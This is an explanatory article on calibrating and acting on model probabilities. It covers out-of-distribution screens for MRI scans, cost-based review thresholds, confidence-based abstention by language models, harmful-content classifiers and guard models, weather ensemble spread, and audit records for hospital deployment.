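The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to choose one. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scans follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.946, the noise test's score on house numbers, would catch about 48% of unfamiliar scans at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 100 of 10,000 scans were unfamiliar, it would catch about 48 and raise 99 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms would be correct. With only 10 unfamiliar scans, it would catch about 5 and raise about 100 false alarms. Staff who check 20 familiar scans for every unfamiliar one may start to ignore the alarms.

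Held-out familiar scans are enough to set the false-alarm rate, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. They provide no information about how many unfamiliar scans the screen will miss. That estimate requires examples of unfamiliar scans and applies only to scans similar to those examples.

Testing the screen on the same examples used to design it makes the estimate of its performance too optimistic. Škvára and colleagues (2018), cited by Nalisnick and colleagues, found that a score based on a variational autoencoder worked well only when they could tune its settings with anomalous data. It is better to hold back whole kinds of change for testing. For example, a developer might tune the screen on blurred and noisy scans, then test it on scans from another manufacturer's machine. The developer should report the results for each kind separately, because an average of 0.85 can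 include a kind on which the screen is close to chance.

The test may also be easier than it looks. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment in which DiffPath had to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from faces. Its AUROC was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the lower-resolution images to match the others, but 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution images instead. The high score came from the blur that enlarging introduces. A hospital that compares scans from two archives could get a similarly misleading score if one archive compresses its files more heavily.

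Finally, an unfamiliar input matters only if the model handles it badly. Postels and colleagues argue that a model's uncertainty measure should be high only for unfamiliar inputs on which the model performs worse. A new label in the corner of every scan might trigger the screen without affecting the diagnosis. Testers should therefore also measure coverage or error rates separately for inputs the screen accepts and inputs it flags.

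### Why no screen catches everything

Every screen has to accept most familiar inputs, so it will also pass an unfamiliar source whose inputs all fall in the accepted region. Suppose one training scan in 1,000 shows a rare disease, and a specialist clinic sends only scans of patients with that disease. Each scan resembles some of the training data, but the group as a whole is very different from the training set. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the typicality test, which can fail even with large batches if the new source's typical set lies inside the model's.

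Checking for more kinds of change also makes each check less sensitive if the total false-alarm rate is fixed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single one-sided check on a normally distributed score has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations and catches 75% of inputs from a source whose average score is 3 standard deviations too high. If 100 independent checks have a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, each threshold rises to about 3.7 standard deviations, and the relevant check catches only 24% of those inputs. A hospital therefore does better by listing the changes it expects, such as new scanners, patient movement, or children in place of adults, and designing checks for those.

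Some changes do not affect the input. Suppose a new disease produces lesions that affect only the frequency lines the scanner skips. The recorded lines would look the same as before, so no screen that uses only those lines could detect the change. The hospital would find out only by following up patients or taking full scans of some of them.

A model can also be wrong about a familiar input. The recorded lines may fit both a healthy brain and one with a lesion, or a language model may have learned a common misconception about an ordinary question. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of familiar scans and 40% of unfamiliar ones, and 1% of scans are unfamiliar. In 10,000 scans, it makes 495 errors on familiar scans and 40 on unfamiliar ones. A perfect screen for unfamiliar scans would catch only those 40, about 7% of all the errors.

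## How to use the probabilities in high-stakes decisions

Most errors occur on familiar inputs that pass the screen, so a hospital also needs a rule for acting on its model's probabilities. The right rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose a missed hazard costs 100 units and a review costs 2, and a review always finds the hazard in time to prevent the harm. If the probability of a hazard is p, skipping the review costs 100p on average, while doing it costs 2. The hospital should review the case whenever

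100p > 2, or p > 0.02

A review is worthwhile when the probability of a hazard, p, exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss. If a review costs 2 and a miss costs 100, this threshold is 0.02, so many cases will need a review even though they are very probably safe. If reviews find only 80% of hazards, each one saves 80p on average, and the threshold rises to 0.025.

This rule minimises the expected cost only if the probabilities are calibrated. If a model reports 0.01 for cases of which 5% are hazardous, nobody reviews them, and each costs 5 on average instead of the 2 that a review would cost. The reverse error adds less in this example. If the model reports 0.03 and only 1% are hazardous, each case is reviewed at a cost of 2, when leaving it unreviewed would cost 1 on average.

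An average calibration score can hide the errors that do the most harm. The table compares two models on 10,000 cases. Each model is miscalibrated on 1,000 of them and calibrated on the rest.

| Reported probability | Actual share of hazards | Expected calibration error | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.004 | 3,000 |
| 0.40 | 70% | 0.030 | 0 |

The second model has more than seven times the calibration error, but the hospital reviews those cases either way, so the error does no harm. A tester should therefore collect enough cases with reported probabilities near the threshold and report their results separately. Among 200 cases given a probability of 0.01, there would be an average of two hazards with a calibrated model and ten with the first model.

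### Answering only when confident

Selective answering means acting on answers whose probability of being correct is above a cutoff and referring the rest to a person. If a wrong answer has a loss of 100 and a referral has a loss of 2, minimizing expected loss gives a cutoff of 0.98.

In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (October 2026) tested a cutoff of 0.90 on 1,273 four-option questions from MedQA, a public set of US medical examination questions. They compared 15 configurations of generative language models with 13 decision models, but examined probabilities only for the decision models.

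ProbabilityBench also tested decision models, which receive a description of a case and a question with fixed options, and return a choice with a probability for each option. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) explains that these models produce a decision in one or a few passes through the network instead of writing it token by token. TypeSafe's decision model, Jev, got 88.3% of the questions right, took a median of 0.33 seconds per question and cost about 3 cents per 1,000 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most accurate generative model, got 96.9% right, but took 2.5 seconds per question and cost 86 cents per 1,000. TypeSafe also claims that Jev is free of hallucinations, which, as Freyer and colleagues explain, means only that its output always fits the requested format.

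The table shows six of the decision models. The last column is based on the costs above and the assumption that the person who receives a referral always answers correctly.

| Decision model | Accuracy on all questions | Share kept at 0.90 or above | Errors among those kept | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 88.3% | 69% | 15 of 877 (1.71%) | 1.80 |
| Liquid d1 | 88.4% | 68% | 16 of 867 (1.85%) | 1.89 |
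| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 89.1% | 77% | 26 of 979 (2.66%) | 2.50 |
| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 16% | 6 of 199 (3.02%) | 2.16 |
| Solar Decide | 82.6% | 80% | 110 of 1,017 (10.82%) | 9.04 |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 59% | 96 of 752 (12.77%) | 8.36 |

Referring every question would cost 2 per question, so only Jev and Liquid d1 save anything at this cutoff. The other seven decision models in the study also had error rates above 2% among the answers they kept. A cutoff of 0.90 is too low for these costs, even for a calibrated model.

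The same cutoff also led to very different error rates across models. The answers kept from Jev had an average stated probability of 98.2%, and 98.3% of them were correct. Those kept from Solar Decide had almost the same average, 97.9%, but only 89.2% were correct. This difference could not have been found from the stated probabilities alone. The least accurate model, Kev 4B, made few confident errors, but it would have referred 84% of the questions.

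Some models also gave different probabilities when asked the same question again, though four of the 13 returned identical probabilities every time. Over three runs, Jev chose the same option for 98% of questions, but its probability for that option stayed exactly the same for only 45%. The average change between two runs was about 0.014. Even a small change like this can move an answer from 0.89 to 0.91. If people review only answers below 0.9, they would then review that answer in one run but not in the next.

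Exam questions are a poor stand-in for clinical care. Each question gives four options and enough information to choose the correct one, whereas a doctor has to think of the possible diagnoses herself and the patient's record may not contain enough information to choose between them. The questions are also public, so some models may have seen them in training. The study did not measure patient outcomes or whether seeing the probabilities would improve doctors' decisions. Its error rates show that models differ, but a hospital cannot use 1.71% as an estimate for its own cases.

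### Whether language models act on their own confidence

A developer could leave the threshold rule to the model by telling it what an error costs and letting it decline to answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and declining scored 0. If the model's probability of being right is c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ. This is positive when

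c > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100.

The researchers stated the penalty in the prompt and varied it up to 100. Even at the highest penalties, the models almost never declined to answer, and their stated confidence hardly changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51% at penalties of 10 or more. Its choices matched what the rule prescribed for its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

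Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. This improved the average score of all ten models on the hard questions. GPT-5-nano's score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost 0.

The paper presents this as a gap between what models know and what they do, but poorly calibrated confidence is also part of the problem. The models' expected calibration errors on these questions ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. Even with the rule enforced, all ten scores remained negative, so declining every question would have scored better. A program outside the model can apply a threshold reliably, but it cannot correct the probabilities it receives. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond better to penalties. A developer can check this easily by changing the penalty in the prompt and counting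 how often the model declines.

### Classifying harmful content

Companies use language models to decide whether a message is harmful, and here too a model with a good calibration score can make dangerous errors. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public test sets into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five general-purpose models in its main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error, 0.127, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items.

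OLMo's calibration error was 0.06 on harmless items and 0.31 on harmful ones, a large difference that is not apparent from its average. Some difference of this kind is normal, because even a calibrated model will look overconfident on the class it more often misses. Confidence was also a poor guide to which of OLMo's decisions to check. When a person reviewed the less confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest was still 25%. For Gemma-2-9B, the same review lowered the error rate from 17% to 8%.

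All six general-purpose models Hu tested were overconfident. Temperature scaling lowered their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Hu points out that it leaves decisions unchanged, which is true when a model flags any item it rates as more likely harmful than not. But rescaling does change decisions when the threshold is based on how bad each kind of error is. The best temperature for OLMo was 2.7, which turns a reported probability of 0.01 into 0.15 and so moves an item from below a threshold of 0.02 to above it.

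The best model also depends on how common harmful messages are. If a share π of messages is harmful and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, Hu's formula for the average cost is

(1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

If 5% of messages are harmful and a miss counts as much as a false alarm, the average loss per message is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the losses are 0.36 and 0.22, so the larger model is better. But when the two errors count equally, flagging nothing would give a loss of only 0.05. A comparison of models should therefore include the option of using no model.

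Hu also tested four guard models, which are trained specifically to detect harmful content. They raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models on average, and were better calibrated, but two of them missed many harmful items (35% for Llama Guard 3 and 50% for ShieldGemma). ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses were harms it wasn't designed to detect.

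Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *Safety Reconstructed*, using likelihoods. Their guard is a diffusion model for text, which hides some of the words and tries to restore them. It does this once under the label "safe" and once under "unsafe", and the score is

log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

Features that make any text easy to predict should largely cancel in the guard's likelihood ratio, as in the ratios used to screen images. On held-out test sets, the guard's average calibration error was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, and it made fewer errors with over 90% confidence than the other leading guards. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. The guard can only estimate lower bounds on the two likelihoods, and the researchers also trained it directly to separate the labels, so the result is good evidence for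 this guard but weaker evidence that likelihood ratios in general are well calibrated.

Lek and colleagues turn the score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If the guard's output is 90% under this assumption but only 1% of a service's messages are unsafe, the odds that the message is unsafe are 9 × 0.01/0.99, or a probability of 8%. The same correction applies to any model calibrated on a balanced test set such as Hu's.

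People may also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out that a calibrated 50% can mean either that half the raters are sure a conversation is unsafe and the other half are sure it is safe, or that every rater is undecided. More evidence can help when raters are undecided. When they are firmly split, referring the conversation to another reviewer only adds a vote, and someone has to decide whose standard applies.

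### Weather forecasts, where the answer arrives within days

A weather service can test its stated uncertainty every day. It runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the resulting forecasts, called an ensemble, are samples of the possible weather. A standard check compares how much the members differ with how wrong their average turns out to be:

spread-to-error ratio = √(average variance of the members) / √(average squared error of their mean)

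In a calibrated ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so the ratio of spread to error should be close to 1. (With 50 members it should be 0.99, because their mean also varies a little by chance.) A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence. If the spread is 1.5 °C and the error is 2.0 °C, the ratio is 0.75, and if the errors are normally distributed, the 90% intervals would contain the actual temperature only 78% of the time.

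Early machine-learning forecasts had a tendency to overconfidence. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains that developers trained them to minimise squared error, which favours smooth forecasts. Smoothing makes the members more alike, so the spread shrinks. (ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.) Newer models avoid this either by using diffusion or by training with a proper score. One such score for a single quantity is the continuous ranked probability score:

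CRPS = average |member − outcome| − ½ × average |member − other member|

The first term rewards members close to the outcome, and the second rewards spread, so identical members lose the benefit of the second term.

ECMWF's generative ensemble, AIFS ENS, uses this kind of training. It went into operation on 1 July 2025 alongside the centre's physics-based ensemble, with 51 forecasts per run (ECMWF, 2025). It was up to 20% better than the physics-based ensemble on some measures. According to ECMWF, version 2 replaced it on 12 May 2026.

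The main calibration fault of AIFS ENS is too much spread. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* reports that the spread is larger than the error for a range of variables, such as temperature about 1.5 km above the ground between days 2 and 8, but does not specify the model version. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) examined wind at a height of about 5.5 km in 207 forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026, when version 1 was in use. AIFS ENS had too much spread early in the forecasts, but beyond about day 10 its ratio of spread to error was the closest to 1 of the three systems compared.

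The starting conditions are a likely cause. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes how ECMWF calibrates its ensembles by tuning the size of the random changes to the starting conditions. AIFS ENS uses changes of the same size as the physics-based ensemble. If AIFS ENS forecasts have smaller errors, these changes will produce too much spread. ECMWF is investigating whether to rescale them.

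Too much spread errs on the side of caution, but it still affects decisions. Suppose a storm warning depends on the wind exceeding a speed two standard deviations above the forecast mean. The correct probability is 2.3%, but an ensemble with 20% too much spread would give 4.8%. A port that closes when the probability exceeds 4% would close unnecessarily.

The ratio is an average, so it can be 1 when the spread is too small on some days and too large on others. Forecasters therefore also use rank histograms. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports nearly flat histograms for a research ensemble not in operational use. The two outer bins together held 3.1–5.5% of cases on day 1 and 4.6–5.2% on day 10, compared with 4% for a calibrated ensemble.

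### What makes a forecast checkable

The outcome of a weather forecast is known within two weeks at most, whatever anyone does in response, because actions such as closing a port do not change the weather. The measurements also come from instruments that are independent of the forecasting model. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares wind forecasts with observations at 9,246 stations. The match is imperfect because the forecasts are for the nearest grid point rather than the exact location of the mast. Neighbouring stations also tend to have the same weather, so one day's results provide much less evidence than 9,246 independent cases would. Forecasts of rare extremes are hard to check because a weather service may record only a few such events in a decade.

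A shortened MRI scan usually has no such outcome, and a full scan on another day may show a patient who has moved or changed. Treatment can also remove the evidence. If a doctor treats a suspected lesion and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or the lesion may never have existed.

The threshold makes the problem worse. If the hospital takes full scans only of patients with a reported probability above 0.02, it learns nothing about the rest, including those reported at 0.01, where the serious error in the first example occurred. The hospital can remedy this by taking full scans of a random sample of the patients whom the rule would have cleared. This takes scanner time and produces few findings, so the hospital has to plan for it.

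Weather services also show why calibration needs rechecking after a change elsewhere in the system. ECMWF's AIFS ENS gets its starting conditions from a physics-based system. When ECMWF prepared a new version of that system, it found that version 1 of AIFS ENS performed worse with the new data, so it trained version 2 on data from the new system and introduced version 2 and the new system on the same day. A hospital that updates its scanner software could face the same problem without noticing, because the reconstructed images might look as good as before.

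### A record to keep before and during use

Before a model goes into use, somebody should write down what the evidence covers, so that others can tell when a case or a change falls outside it. The table gives invented entries for the MRI example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability of a lesion wider than 8 mm in the unmeasured part of the scan |
| Population | Adults referred for a brain scan on the hospital's two current scanners |
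| Test | 2,000 full scans from 2,000 patients, thinned and reconstructed, with separate results for reported probabilities below 0.05 |
| Coverage by group | Results and number of cases for each scanner, age group, and patients who moved |
| Screen | Threshold set for 1% false alarms, with the share of blurred scans and of scans from another manufacturer that it catches |
| Threshold | Review above 0.02, based on costs of 100 and 2, with the name of the person who approved them |
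| Recheck | Date of the next check, the changes that require an earlier one, and the result that would suspend use |

The record should give the exact version of the model and its settings, including the prompt for a language model. If an outside company runs the model, the hospital may not be told about updates. It can look for them by running the same cases through the model every week and checking whether the probabilities change more than they normally do.

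A hospital can spot some warning signs without knowing the outcomes. If the share of scans above the threshold doubles in a month, either the patients or the model's behaviour has changed. Only audited cases can show whether the probabilities are still right. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A hospital that tests a calibrated model every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it needs a stricter level or a test designed for repeated use.

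An audit that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this probability falls to 5% when r is about 1%, so an audit of 300 cases with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. One failure in 300 cases raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, which is still below the review threshold of 2%, and two failures raise it to about 2.1%, which is above the threshold.
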